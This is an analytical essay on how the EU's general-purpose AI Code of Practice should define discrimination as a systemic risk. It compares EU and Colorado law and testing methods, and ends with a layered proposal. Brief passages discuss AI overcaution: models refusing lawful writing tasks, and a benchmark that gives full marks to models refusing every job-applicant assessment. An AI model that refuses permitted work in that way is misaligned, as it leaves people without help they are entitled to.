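Even the number of people affected depends on whether it includes everyone exposed to the bias or only those who lose an interview. In the large group, a million people lose an interview, but all 100 million have a slightly worse chance of getting one, so the broader count is 100 times higher. For the small minority, both counts are 50,000.

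Recital 110 gives some support to treating harm to a small minority as a systemic risk. It refers to "risks to individuals, communities or societies" and, as the European Commission's page shows, to effects on "an entire community". The second phrase is about an event that sets off a chain reaction, so it is an imperfect fit for low scores that accumulate gradually. Still, the wording suggests that lawmakers were not thinking only of the EU's total population.

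The Act separately requires that the impact can be "propagated at scale across the value chain", which concerns how a harm spreads from the model into other products. If one national authority used a model to wrong all 50,000 members of the minority, the harm would be terrible but might not spread any further. The harm would clearly have spread through the value chain if 300 employers each rejected a few dozen of them because of the same model.

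The choice of measure also affects testing. A random sample of 10,000 people from the EU's population would include about one member of the small minority, so a provider would miss the problem unless it deliberately sought out that group. The large group is easy to find, but its disadvantage is small. To reliably detect a fall in the interview rate from 50% to 49%, a provider would need roughly 40,000 applications from each group it compares, although paired tests can require fewer.

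A sensible provider would report both the count and the rate, along with the number of products involved and what the victims lost. It could treat a risk as large-scale if either the count or the rate was high, with a minimum number of victims to exclude cases like the ten dialect speakers. The minimum would be somewhat arbitrary, but so is the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations.

### Do other laws deal with discrimination better?

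The drafters' second reason for shortening the list was that other rules dealt better with some of the risks. In the third draft, they named the AI Act's chapters on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the Digital Markets Act (DMA). They did not name the equality directives, which are the EU's main laws against discrimination.

The table shows roughly what these laws would do about three kinds of bias.

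| Law | Hostel address lowers a CV score | Chatbot gives less educated users worse answers | Very large social network shows well-paid job adverts mainly to men |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk rules | Covers hiring software, from December 2027 | Usually nothing | Covers targeted job adverts, from December 2027 |
| GDPR | May let the applicant contest the decision | Protects users' data, not the quality of answers | Limits the use of personal data |
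| DSA | Nothing | Applies only if the chatbot is part of a very large platform or search engine | Requires the network to assess the risk |
| DMA | Nothing | Nothing | Almost nothing |

**The high-risk rules** are the best candidate for covering the hostel case, because they apply to recruitment software and require its provider to manage risks to fundamental rights. Whether a penalty for seeming poor is such a risk again depends on what "non-discrimination" means.

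The software company must manage only the risks that it can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. CDT also concludes that this duty won't cover bias that comes from the underlying model. That goes too far, since the company could delete addresses before the model sees them. But it would first have to know about the problem, and CDT notes that the third draft did not require model providers to tell software companies how they had checked their training data for bias.

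CDT also argues that the duty to examine training data for bias applies only if the same company provides both the model and the high-risk system. A separate duty to assess the impact on fundamental rights applies to public authorities but to few private companies, so it would not normally cover a staffing agency. Where the high-risk rules do apply, they may be hard to follow. *It's complicated* found that their requirements on data and on monitoring results are often inconsistent, and questioned whether companies could feasibly do all the required computation.

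These rules have also been delayed since the drafters relied on them. In March 2025, most were due to apply from August 2026. The amending law of July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery and medical devices. The Commission can already enforce the duties on systemic risk, so for 16 months from August 2026 it can ask a model's provider about systemic risks in hiring while the company that sells the hiring software does not yet have any high-risk duties.

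The postponement weakens the drafters' claim for now, but it doesn't prove them wrong, because a temporary gap is a poor reason for a permanent rule. The limits that CDT identified, however, will remain after 2027.

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. The woman in the hostel might use the same reasoning to demand that a human reconsider her application. But she would have to suspect that something was wrong, she would be challenging only a single decision, and the GDPR does not prohibit employers from counting a hostel address against an applicant.

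It is also uncertain how far the GDPR applies to the model itself. CDT reports that, according to Europe's data protection authorities, a model falls outside the law if it counts as anonymous, which has to be assessed case by case.

**Platform law.** The DSA requires only very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess risks to fundamental rights. A model provider has this duty only if it also runs such a service. CDT cites an early analysis which found that platforms' first reports focused on risks from users and neglected risks from the design of their services, including their algorithms.

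The DSA matters more when a platform builds a model into its service. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, a company that meets its DSA duties is then presumed to meet the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. Hacker and colleagues accept this only if the company examines how the model and the platform make each other's risks worse. For example, a recommendation system might show a model's biased output mostly to the people it harms.

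The DMA contributes very little. It regulates the market power of a few large technology companies and, as CDT points out, does not require them to assess risks to fundamental rights.

### Who is best placed to act

The drafters' claim is most persuasive as a point about what companies know. A company that sells hiring software knows what its product does, whereas a model's provider has to guess. In their submission, industry critics of the third draft similarly objected to making model providers cover deployment scenarios that the Act already regulates as AI systems.

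The joint letter published by CDT replies that the Act requires providers to assess systemic risks even if someone else must also assess them. It adds that risks to fundamental rights are linked to how providers train and adjust their models. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, compares a general-purpose model to a car engine, which regulators test once instead of separately certifying every vehicle that uses it.

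The comparison works for some kinds of bias but not others. A provider can test in advance whether its model marks down CVs with hostel addresses, because scoring CVs is an obvious use. If the provider removes the penalty, hundreds of software companies don't each have to find it. But the provider can't foresee every bias that customers will create with their own data and instructions, just as an engine test can't show whether a car has good brakes.

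This is a reason to divide the work, but the provider should still do part of it. Under the Code, model providers already have to address cyberattacks, even though these are crimes under other laws and banks and hospitals have their own duties to guard against them.

The joint letter also rejects the idea that the Code should stay close to companies' existing safety frameworks to make compliance easy. Many of those frameworks, including Meta's and Google's at the time, left out bias and discrimination. Using them to decide which risks are systemic would let companies keep a risk out of the law because they had already neglected it.

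## Should illegality mark the limit?

Four industry papers in the German parliament's lobby register criticise the Code in detail, but none argues for the word "illegal" in the early drafts. In one of them, *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, a group of model providers asked the drafters to delete discrimination from the list altogether.

There are still four reasonable arguments for limiting the risk to illegal discrimination. The limit might make providers' duties predictable, leave decisions about inequality to elected lawmakers, give testers a threshold, and keep models from suppressing lawful speech or favouring some groups.

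The main case against limiting the risk to illegal discrimination comes from CDT Europe's comments on the first draft. CDT Europe argued that providers may test too narrowly because it is unclear how discrimination law applies to models. It added that equality bodies already see gaps in the list of protected characteristics, and that none of the other risks in the draft had to be illegal.

### Companies should know their duties in advance

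One argument for limiting the duty to illegal discrimination is that it is unfair to fine a company for breaking a rule it could not have known. The Commission can fine a provider that neglects a systemic risk. Companies can learn what equality law prohibits from statutes and decades of judgments, but a category such as "harmful bias" might leave them guessing what an official will object to.

Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025) write in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* that closed lists of protected characteristics create considerable certainty. They write that private companies especially need this certainty because discrimination law restricts their freedom to choose whom they deal with.

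Industry groups have also asked for certainty, but only in general terms. A joint statement published by EuroISPA (2025), an association of internet service providers, called the Code a potentially "valuable tool to create legal certainty". ACT (2024), a trade group for app developers, wanted the Code to list only foreseeable risks that are reasonably related to a model's intended uses. This differs from a limit to illegal discrimination, because a harm can be easy to foresee even if no law forbids it. Scoring job applications is an ordinary use of a language model, so lower scores for applicants with hostel addresses could well count as a risk under ACT's test.

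Equality law is also less predictable than defenders of the limit assume. According to Zuiderveen Borgesius, Baranowska and colleagues (2024), an organisation can be fined for indirect discrimination even if it or its AI system discriminated by accident. Defenders could fairly reply that such an organisation at least knew the rule, but a model's provider often can't tell whether the rule applies, because that depends on what its customers do with the model.

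A duty to assess a risk can be less precise than a prohibition. A company needs to know exactly what is prohibited to avoid doing it, but it can assess a risk once it knows where to look. "Check whether the model marks people down for seeming poor" is a clear instruction, even if nobody has decided how large a penalty is wrong. "Check for illegal discrimination" sounds more exact but gives an engineer much less guidance on which CVs to compare.

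The Digital Services Act already requires very large platforms to assess their systemic risks. It lists negative effects on fundamental rights separately from illegal content, so those effects don't have to involve anything illegal.

The argument is stronger once a provider has found an unacceptable risk, because the provider must then reduce the risk or withhold the model, which is close to a prohibition. But limiting the risk to illegal discrimination would not prevent a dispute at that point, since the provider and the AI Office could just as easily disagree about equality law.

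### Elected lawmakers should decide which inequalities are wrong

People disagree about whether employers should be allowed to prefer applicants from expensive schools, or landlords to prefer tenants with permanent jobs. In a democracy, elected lawmakers should decide such questions, and nobody elected the Code's drafters or the companies that sign it. If discrimination law reflects what lawmakers have decided, a code that goes further replaces their judgement with that of its drafters and signatories.

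Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius agree that listing a characteristic is a political choice and that lists written by lawmakers have more democratic legitimacy than additions by judges. Industry papers make similar complaints about other parts of the Code. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* objects to measures that "lack a legal basis and contradict legislative agreements". Its examples include copyright rules and compulsory outside assessments, but not discrimination.

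*Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft* objects to treating the Act's recitals as enforceable obligations. The objection concerns copyright, but a defender of the word "illegal" could make the same objection about discrimination, because the critics' strongest textual support is Recital 110.

However, lawmakers also wrote the AI Act, and neither its definition of systemic risk nor Recital 110 limits discrimination to the illegal kind. If a code may not add to what lawmakers agreed, it is hard to see why a code may remove part of it. The Act's negotiators made this argument in *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, calling it "dangerous" and "undemocratic" to narrow the law through a code. They were objecting to the March 2025 demotion rather than to the word "illegal", but adding that word also narrows the law.

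The negotiators cite judgments in which the EU's Court of Justice held that only the legislature may adopt the essential rules on a subject. Those judgments concern powers that lawmakers delegate to other institutions, so they apply only loosely to a voluntary code.

Discrimination law also does not reliably show what lawmakers think about discrimination based on poverty. The treaty article behind the equality directives does not cover poverty, so its absence from the directives does not mean that EU lawmakers considered such discrimination and found it acceptable. National lawmakers have considered it and reached different conclusions. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that discrimination law is only partly harmonised within the EU. A provider that wanted to defer to the legislature would therefore have to choose between legislatures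 that disagree.

The work of equality bodies, which CDT Europe points to, shows that specialists see gaps in the law, but not that voters or parliaments want to fill them. A defender of the limit could reply that these bodies should take their case to parliament.

A broader category in the Code would not ban discrimination against the poor or change employers' legal duties, so that is not a good answer. Providers' test results might even help lawmakers, who would otherwise have to decide whether to legislate without knowing how common the problem is.

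The industry's own complaints about copyright are also a reason not to limit the risk to illegal discrimination. *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code* argues that only courts should interpret copyright law, and that the draft gave this power to the AI Office. That limit would create the same problem for equality law, because the AI Office would have to form its own view of what the law prohibits to check whether a provider had missed any illegal discrimination.

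### Testers need a threshold

A test on thousands of CVs will always find some differences in how a model scores applicants. For example, people who list chess as a hobby might score slightly higher than people who list darts. Engineers can't treat every such difference as a danger, so they need a rule for deciding which ones matter. Equality law provides a public rule that the provider did not write and cannot quietly relax.

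*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, the industry text closest to this argument, recommends that the listed risks be "specific, clear, and assessable at model level". It also proposes that providers describe how they handle harmful training data only for material they can judge with "more legal clarity", such as child sexual abuse material.

A legal threshold works well in that example because such material is illegal almost regardless of who holds it or why, so a provider can recognise it without knowing anything about its customers. But whether a low score for a CV is legal depends on the field, the local population and the employer's reasons.

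*Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code* complains that discrimination is contextual, depends heavily on how others deploy the model, and is therefore "especially difficult to measure at the model layer". That draft already covered only illegal discrimination, so the word "illegal" had evidently not given these providers a threshold they could use.

Legal scholars don't find the threshold easy to apply either. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023) is subtitled "Why the Law is not a Decision Tree". In lecture slides, Zuiderveen Borgesius describes the ban on indirect discrimination as "nuanced, but vague".

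One legal uncertainty is how closely a proxy has to match a protected characteristic. European Futures' *Algorithmic discrimination in Europe* considers this unsettled since *Jyske Finans*, a 2017 judgment in which the Court of Justice refused to treat an applicant's country of birth as a proxy for his ethnicity. Because judges can disagree about country of birth, an engineer is unlikely to be able to tell whether a postcode counts as a proxy.

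Suppose a provider's tests find 40 differences between groups of applicants. Its lawyers decide that five, such as lower scores for Roma names, would be illegal in almost any use, and that ten would almost always be legal. Whether the other 25 are legal depends on who uses the model and where. If the provider drops these 25, it will probably miss some illegal discrimination. If it keeps them, it has to investigate 30 of the 40 differences, so limiting the investigation to illegal discrimination reduces its work by only a quarter.

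A provider can't know whether a model's penalty for hostel addresses is indirect ethnic discrimination until it has run tests, found the penalty and checked who lives in hostels. A company that has to look only for illegal discrimination would probably start from the list of protected characteristics and never test the address. This is CDT Europe's worry about "unnecessarily narrow evaluations", and it seems the best of its three arguments.

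A broader category does not provide a threshold either, and a provider that sets its own has an interest in a lenient one. Illegality could still help with the clearest cases, such as lower scores for Roma names, which a provider could treat as the most serious kind of finding. The provider would then be using the law to rank its findings, but not to decide what to look for.

### The other risks did not have to be illegal

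CDT Europe saw "no unique justification" for limiting the discrimination category to illegal discrimination. None of the other five risks in the first draft depended on illegality. These were cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, and persuasion and manipulation.

This comparison proves little for cyberattacks and weapons, because nearly every cyberattack or chemical attack is a crime, so the word "illegal" would have excluded almost nothing. Persuasion is a much better comparison, because advertisers and politicians legally persuade people every day, just as employers legally choose between applicants. A category covering all persuasion would be as unmanageable as one covering every difference in treatment.

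The drafters dealt with this problem in the second draft by limiting the entry to "harmful" manipulation, a change that *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code* welcomed. They could have used the same adjective for discrimination, as Recital 110 does for bias. "Harmful" is vaguer than "illegal", but the drafters evidently thought providers could apply it.

### Lawful speech and favouritism

The last argument for the limit is that providers have less reason to interfere with lawful output if the category covers only illegal discrimination. A company that has to reduce discriminatory output may train its model to avoid anything that could offend. The model might then refuse to write a novel with a snobbish narrator, or to help a politician argue for lower benefits, although both are legal. A company that has to close a gap in scores between groups may also overcorrect and make its model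 favour the group it used to penalise.

CDT Europe itself makes the argument about speech, but for other risks. In the same comments, it asks the drafters to define systemic risks "more narrowly and clearly" to protect free expression. Knowledge that helps someone develop a vaccine can be hard to separate from knowledge that helps someone make a biological weapon. Every political campaign tries to persuade people, and what counts as disinformation often depends on one's politics. CDT Europe wanted to add sexual abuse material to the list, but even there it warns that careless enforcement could affect sex education.

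CDT Europe wants a broader discrimination category and narrower definitions of other risks. These demands are compatible if the discrimination category is about decisions, and CDT Europe's proposed replacement does focus on decisions with serious consequences for people. Removing bias from the score a model gives an application does not prevent anyone from expressing an opinion.

CDT Europe argues less consistently. To show that discrimination need not be illegal to count as a systemic risk, it points out that other risks in the draft often cover conduct that fundamental rights may protect. A few pages later, it criticises the draft for defining some of those risks too broadly. A safer argument would have been that no category should depend on illegality, but that the draft should state clearly which harm each one covers.

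Limiting the category to decisions also has a drawback, because it would leave out generated stories that cast one ethnic group as criminals, where the conflict with free expression is hardest to resolve. But a separate exclusion for lawful expression, like the one in the second draft, would protect novelists without the word "illegal", whose main remaining effect would be to exclude people like the woman in the hostel.

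Some models already favour poorer college applicants or female job applicants, so there is some evidence for the worry about favouritism. But limiting the category to illegal discrimination is an odd remedy, because it would miss some of that favouritism. The category could still cover a model that favours women, since equality law also protects men, but it would not normally cover one that favours people in hostels.

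A provider could deal with both problems by limiting gaps in either direction. Suppose a model takes two points off applications with a hostel address, and after retraining it adds one point instead. If the provider allows a gap of at most half a point either way, the model fails both times. Some people would reject this rule because they think a modest advantage for disadvantaged applicants is fair. The Code would have to specify whether such an advantage is acceptable, which it avoids doing if it refers only to "illegal" discrimination.

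### Closed, semi-closed and open lists

Lawmakers have faced a similar choice for decades when writing discrimination law. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius compare three approaches: closed lists; "semi-closed" lists, which are open but give examples; and fully open rules, which name no characteristics and require equal treatment.

| | Closed list | Semi-closed list | Fully open rule |
|---|---|---|---|
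| Example | EU equality directives | Article 21 of the EU Charter | Article 20 of the EU Charter ("Everyone is equal before the law") |
| Certainty | High | Moderate, because the examples serve as benchmarks | Low until courts have decided many cases |
| Flexibility | Low, because lawmakers must add new characteristics | Courts can add characteristics similar to the examples | Courts can examine any difference in treatment |
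| Control by judges | They apply the list | They develop a list that lawmakers began | They decide which differences matter |

Some Dutch insurers charged more for car insurance if the customer's house number included a letter, as in 4A. Under a closed list, a customer could object only by connecting the letter to a listed characteristic such as ethnic origin. Under a semi-closed list, she could challenge the price directly, though the court might find a house number too unlike the listed examples. A fully open rule would also let her challenge the price, but it would let car owners sue over small tax differences between models, and judges would spend time on trivial cases.

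Closed lists are less certain in practice than on paper, because people look for ways around them. Blood banks in the Netherlands used to reject sexually active gay men because of the risk of HIV. Dutch equality law had no exception for public health, so its text suggested that this was unlawful direct discrimination. But the country's Equal Treatment Commission decided that the rule was based on sexual behaviour and so discriminated only indirectly, which allowed it to accept the health justification.

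Closed lists also work badly for combinations of characteristics. Each characteristic may have its own exceptions, and a judge may not know which exceptions apply when an employer rejects a lesbian Muslim woman because she is all three.

For decisions made with AI, Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius recommend a semi-closed list of protected characteristics, with an open possibility for companies to justify what they do. They admit that this "does not create a high level of legal certainty". They accept that because algorithms can sort people by many unexpected features, and because courts could gradually recognise poverty as a suspect reason for treating people differently. They also advise against simply adding new characteristics to the existing closed lists.

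Two scholars who explain why companies value closed lists still reject them for AI, which weakens the argument from foreseeability. They are discussing laws that can make a company's decision unlawful, and a duty to assess risks should need less certainty than those laws do.

When a law uses a semi-closed list, people tend to assume that the unnamed characteristics matter less. If the Code named sex and ethnic origin as examples and added "or other status", a busy provider might test only for discrimination based on those two.

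### When the provider fills in the category

When a discrimination law has an open list of protected grounds, an independent judge decides what else belongs on it after hearing from the person who was harmed. The final Code lets the provider decide what its risk category covers, and the person harmed has no part in that decision.

Widening the category beyond illegal discrimination can therefore protect fewer people if assessment becomes optional. Suppose ten providers have to assess illegal discrimination. All ten test their models for ethnic bias, and none tests for bias against people in hostels. The Code then drops the word "illegal" but makes the assessment optional. Four providers still treat discrimination as a systemic risk, and one of them adds tests for bias against people in poverty. People in hostels gain protection at that one provider, but ethnic minorities lose it at six.

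If the choice is left to providers, independent assessors would also examine only the risks that the provider had identified, according to the joint civil society letter that CDT (2025) published. The letter also describes how providers could argue that they don't need to tell the companies that build on their models about optional risks they had not selected. The staffing agency's software supplier might then never hear about the hostel penalty.

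This doesn't justify the word "illegal", because the drafters could have removed it and still kept discrimination on the mandatory list. But critics who care mainly about results should probably prefer a mandatory category limited to illegal discrimination over an unlimited one that most providers ignore. CDT Europe itself expected providers to prioritize the risks that the Code specifically highlights.

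Hugging Face's proposal would take some of the choice away from providers. Hugging Face objected to risk categories "chosen, framed, operationalized, and measured by a few developers", and proposed that an outside body, such as the AI Office's scientific panel, direct research into risks and how to reduce them. One topic it suggested was how biases from different uses of the same model add up, which resembles the case of the woman in the hostel, who is rejected by several organisations.

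Such a panel could publish a list of groups to test and update it as evidence came in. Providers would know in advance which tests to run, and they couldn't leave out poverty just because it was inconvenient. The panel could decide which inequalities are worth measuring, but it should not decide which are wrong, because it would have no more of a democratic mandate than the Code's drafters. Lawmakers could then decide what should follow from the results.

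## Alternative definitions tested on the same cases

The drafters of the Code did not have to choose between "illegal discrimination" and a bare mention of "non-discrimination". Lawmakers, researchers and campaigners have written other definitions, and five of them differ enough to be worth comparing on the same cases:

- A model gives the same CV a lower score under a foreign-sounding name.
- A model gives a homeless patient worse medical advice than other patients with the same symptoms.
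- Interview software built on a model gives lower ratings to people with a regional working-class accent.
- A bookkeeper lays out her CV in two columns. The model reads straight across both, muddles the dates and concludes that she hasn't worked for nine years. Every employer she applies to uses this model.
- A provider charges €200 a month for its best model. People who can't afford it use a free one, which gives worse advice about contracts, benefits and health.

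### Unlawful treatment: Colorado's law

In 2024, Colorado passed a broad AI law that gave developers and deployers a duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. Its replacement removes that duty and the requirement for deployers to set up risk management programmes, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* by EPIC, an American privacy group. The Senate passed the new law by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, and the governor signed it on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado General Assembly's page *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

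The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It has no separate definition of discrimination. Under section 6-1-1707, developers and deployers may be liable for "unlawful discrimination under state anti-discrimination laws" if their software materially influenced a "consequential decision". Such decisions concern education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services.

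Courts divide the blame according to each company's fault. If a staffing agency's software illegally marked down applicants with foreign names, a court might assign 60% of the fault to the developer and 40% to the agency. But the developer is liable under this section only for uses it intended, marketed or otherwise provided for.

This makes it easy for providers of general-purpose models to avoid the law's requirements. The law exempts chatbots that nobody markets or configures for consequential decisions, as long as their terms of use prohibit using their output for such decisions. A company also doesn't count as a developer if others build its component into decision-making software without its actual knowledge. The EU's Code is stricter because it asks providers to consider uses they can reasonably foresee.

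The woman in the hostel would get little help from Colorado's rule on discrimination, but more from the rest of the law. Anyone who loses an opportunity in a decision that the software materially influenced is entitled to an explanation of the software's role within 30 days, whatever the reason for the low score. She could ask what types of personal data the software used, which might reveal that it used her address. She could also ask for a human to reconsider her application, where commercially reasonable. A narrow definition of discrimination is less harmful when the people it doesn't cover have rights like these.

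It is uncertain when the law will be enforced. The attorney general was still working on detailed rules in October 2026. The US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations (Crenshaw 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The legal news site LawFuel reported that a court had suspended enforcement while the AI company xAI challenges the law. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan 2026) nevertheless describes 1 January as the deadline for companies to comply.

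### A longer list of characteristics: AIR 2024

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* is a taxonomy of 314 risks drawn from eight government policies and 16 company policies. Its section on discrimination and bias combines each of 20 protected characteristics with three kinds of discriminatory activity, which makes 60 risks. Treatment can count as a risk whether or not a law prohibits it.

The list includes everything in the EU's equality directives and adds, among others, nationality, geographic region, caste, occupation, health conditions, genetic information and "predicted personality". It does not include income, housing, education or social class.

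These gaps reflect the documents the taxonomy draws on. One of them, the AI Act, mentions people in "a specific social or economic situation" in its ban on exploiting vulnerable people. But the taxonomy files this ban under "perpetuating harmful beliefs", a type of hate and toxicity, so its list of protected characteristics doesn't include poverty. Google's policy, also in the collection, was more flexible. It prohibited content with unfair effects on people, "particularly" effects related to sensitive or protected characteristics, so it could also cover effects related to other characteristics.

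### The Charter's open list: Article 34 of the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) already uses an open list to define a systemic risk. Article 34 requires very large platforms and search engines to assess four categories of risk, which Hacker and colleagues summarise as illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, harm to public debate and elections, and harm to minors and public well-being. The fundamental rights named in Article 34 include the right to non-discrimination in Article 21 of the EU Charter, whose open list of protected grounds includes social origin and property.

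The Charter does not normally bind private companies, but this matters less here because Article 34 requires a platform to find out whether its service has actual or foreseeable negative effects on the right in Article 21. A company can do that even if it has no duty to respect the right itself, and Article 34 doesn't allow users to sue it for breaching that right. The Code could use Article 34's wording for model providers.

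### Bias in important decisions: CDT Europe's proposal

CDT Europe proposed that the category cover "bias and discrimination in any highly consequential decision-making context". It also wanted to delete "large-scale", because general-purpose models are widely used anyway and the qualifier might lead providers to neglect small minorities.

CDT Europe explained which decisions it meant by citing Article 20 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and quoting a description of decisions that have legal effects on a person or "similarly significantly" affect them. The quoted words come from Article 22, on automated decisions, not Article 20, which covers people's right to take their data to another company.

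The correction matters somewhat in practice because Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If the Code copied the whole article, a staffing agency might escape the definition by having an employee glance at each score before rejecting the applicant. CDT Europe evidently wanted to borrow only the part about how serious a decision must be, so a drafter should copy that part and leave out "solely".

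### Inequality as such: Uuk and colleagues' taxonomy

The broadest definition, Uuk and colleagues' entry on discrimination, covers creating, perpetuating or exacerbating "inequalities and biases at a large-scale". It doesn't require a protected characteristic, a decision, or even different treatment, since a model that treats everyone alike can still make an existing inequality worse.

This entry overlaps with two others in the same taxonomy. "Economy" includes growing wealth inequality and the exploitation of workers, and "Power" covers the concentration of economic, military or political power. The overlap is harmless in a survey of academic literature, but in a code it could leave a provider unsure where to report a problem.

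### How the definitions treat the five cases

The table shows whether each case would count as discrimination under each definition if the Code adopted it. For the first definition, the EU's equality directives replace Colorado's laws. A case that counts would still have to meet the AI Act's other conditions for a systemic risk.

| Case | Illegal discrimination | AIR 2024 list | Charter Article 21 | Important decisions | Inequality |
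|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign-sounding name | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, at scale |
| Homeless patient | Only through a protected characteristic | Only through a listed characteristic | Probably | Only if it affects a decision about treatment | Yes, at scale |
| Regional working-class accent | Usually not | Region but not class | Probably | Yes | Yes, at scale |
| Two-column CV | No | No | Probably not | Probably | Doubtful |
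| Best model only for those who pay | No | No | Doubtful | No | Yes, at scale |

**Names.** All five definitions cover the lower scores for foreign-sounding names, though coverage under the first is a little less certain. The equality directives protect ethnic origin but not nationality, so a company might argue that its model responded to signs of foreign nationality. That argument would probably fail, because a name is usually stronger evidence of ethnic origin than a passport is. The AIR list includes both characteristics, so nobody would have to decide which one the model had responded to.

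**The homeless patient.** In healthcare, the directives would cover this patient mainly if the worse advice amounted to ethnic discrimination. The AIR list would cover the patient if the advice was worse because of a presumed health condition, such as addiction, but not if it was worse because the patient had no home. Article 21 fits much better, because homelessness is close to "property" and the list is not exhaustive anyway.

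CDT Europe's definition depends on who asks for the advice. If a hospital's software recommends fewer tests and the doctor agrees, the definition applies because somebody has made an important decision about the patient. A patient who asks a chatbot whether his chest pain can wait until morning isn't covered, since nobody has made a decision about him, even though a bad answer could kill him. A drafter could fix this by adding advice that people rely on for their health, money or legal rights.

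In the accent case, a docker and a barrister from the same city may speak very differently. If a model marks down only the docker, it is reacting to class rather than region, and the AIR list does not include class. If it marks down both compared with people from the capital, the list applies because the difference is regional. Article 21 covers the docker more naturally, since its list includes "social origin".

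**The two-column CV.** The bookkeeper has lost a lot of work because of a silly mistake, but she doesn't belong to any group that the first three definitions recognise. CDT Europe's definition covers her if "bias" includes any systematic error, as it does in statistics, but not if it means prejudice against a kind of person.

Even the inequality definition may not cover her. She is one person, and if the model misreads 30,000 other two-column CVs, their senders may be rich or poor. Uuk and colleagues list "algorithmic monoculture", but as a source of systemic risk, not as a risk itself. It would explain why the same misreading of her CV recurs at different employers, but it doesn't settle whether the result is discrimination.

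Only the inequality definition clearly covers the case of the expensive model. A lawyer could stretch "property" in Article 21 to cover it, but the provider offers everyone the same price. If the difference in quality between a free and a paid model is discrimination, then the difference between a cheap and an expensive solicitor would seem to be discrimination too.

There is also a practical reason to deal with the expensive model under a risk other than discrimination. Paired tests would show no fault in either model, and retraining wouldn't help. The remedy would be a lower price, a better free model or public funding. The problem seems to fit better under economic security, which the Code already mentions among its examples of possible risks.

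### Can a provider test for it before release?

Paired tests work for the name, accent and homeless-patient cases under any of the definitions. The definitions differ in how well they specify which pairs a provider should write and when it has written enough.

Under the illegality definition, a provider can measure a gap but often can't tell whether it would be illegal. The AIR list gives clearer instructions, at least for one characteristic at a time. Its 20 characteristics make 190 pairs to test, and combinations matter, as Claude 3 Opus's much worse answers for less educated Iranian users show. A provider using the AIR list would still miss that gap because the list doesn't include education.

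*AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), a benchmark based on the AIR list, consists of 5,694 prompts that ask a model to do something risky, and the score is the share that the model refuses. This can show whether a model would help a landlord keep out older tenants, but not whether the model itself would rate an older tenant lower.

The difference is clearest in the latest version, *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026). GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored a perfect 1.00 on discrimination, but only because their providers' filters blocked every prompt before it reached the model. The other models' scores ranged from 0.24 for Mistral Large to 0.84 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

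In the category of automated decision-making, nine of the twelve unfiltered models scored 0.05 or less. These scores do not show that the models treat people unequally, because the tests reward refusal. A model that refused every request to assess a job applicant would get full marks, though it would be useless to a staffing agency, while one that assessed applicants perfectly fairly might get zero. A provider that wanted to test for unequal treatment would therefore have to write new tests for the AIR list.

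Article 21 gives a provider examples of characteristics to start from, though an engineer would have to translate "social origin" into details that appear on a CV, such as a school or a parent's job. CDT Europe's definition, by contrast, narrows down the situations to test but names no groups. The seven fields in Colorado's law would make a good list of situations, and combining them with a list of characteristics would produce a workable set of tests.

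The inequality definition is the hardest to test before release because a model's effects on inequality depend on who buys it and what they do with it. Uuk and colleagues compare systemic risks to climate change because both tend to build up gradually and have many causes. A provider can forecast such effects but cannot observe them in a laboratory.

### Could a regulator find a breach?

The AI Office would only have to show that a provider had failed to assess or reduce a risk. This is easiest with the AIR list, because an official could check which of its 20 characteristics the provider had tested.

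The illegality definition would draw the AI Office into disputes about equality law. Colorado avoids this by leaving discrimination to actions under existing law and giving its attorney general simpler questions, such as whether a company explained its decision within 30 days and kept its records for three years. The parts of the law that look easiest to enforce don't depend on a definition of discrimination. Even so, until 2030 the attorney general must normally give a company 60 days to fix a violation if he thinks it can be fixed, unless the violation was knowing or repeated.

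Experience with the DSA suggests that an open list is harder to enforce. Hacker and colleagues report criticism that the DSA has no core definition of systemic risk, which leaves its meaning open to political pressure and negotiation with the platforms. They also describe a "convergence problem", in which experts from different disciplines identify risks in incompatible ways, with no principled method for choosing between them.

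In the accent case, a provider could pick whichever expert gave the most convenient answer. A lawyer might ask whether the accent reveals social origin, a statistician whether the gap exceeds half a point, and a sociologist whether people with the accent have stopped applying. Despite these problems, Hacker and colleagues think the DSA identifies systemic risks better than the AI Act does.

Under CDT Europe's definition, a regulator could check that a provider had examined hiring, lending and other important decisions. The regulator would find it harder to establish that the provider had overlooked a particular bias, because the definition doesn't say which biases count. If the risk were defined as inequality as such, a regulator would have to connect a change in society to one provider among many, which would rarely be possible.

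### A layered version

None of the five definitions is both broad enough and easy enough to enforce. A code could combine their strengths by attaching different duties to different kinds of harm.

| Layer | What it covers | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Required core | The six characteristics in the EU's equality directives, whether or not a difference would be illegal | Test every covered model, set a limit and reduce any larger gap before release |
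| Named list | Further characteristics, such as signs of poverty, type of housing, schooling, accent and dialect | Test every covered model, report the gaps to the AI Office and justify any that remain |
| Open duty | Any other systematic disadvantage of which there are signs | Investigate it and record the result |

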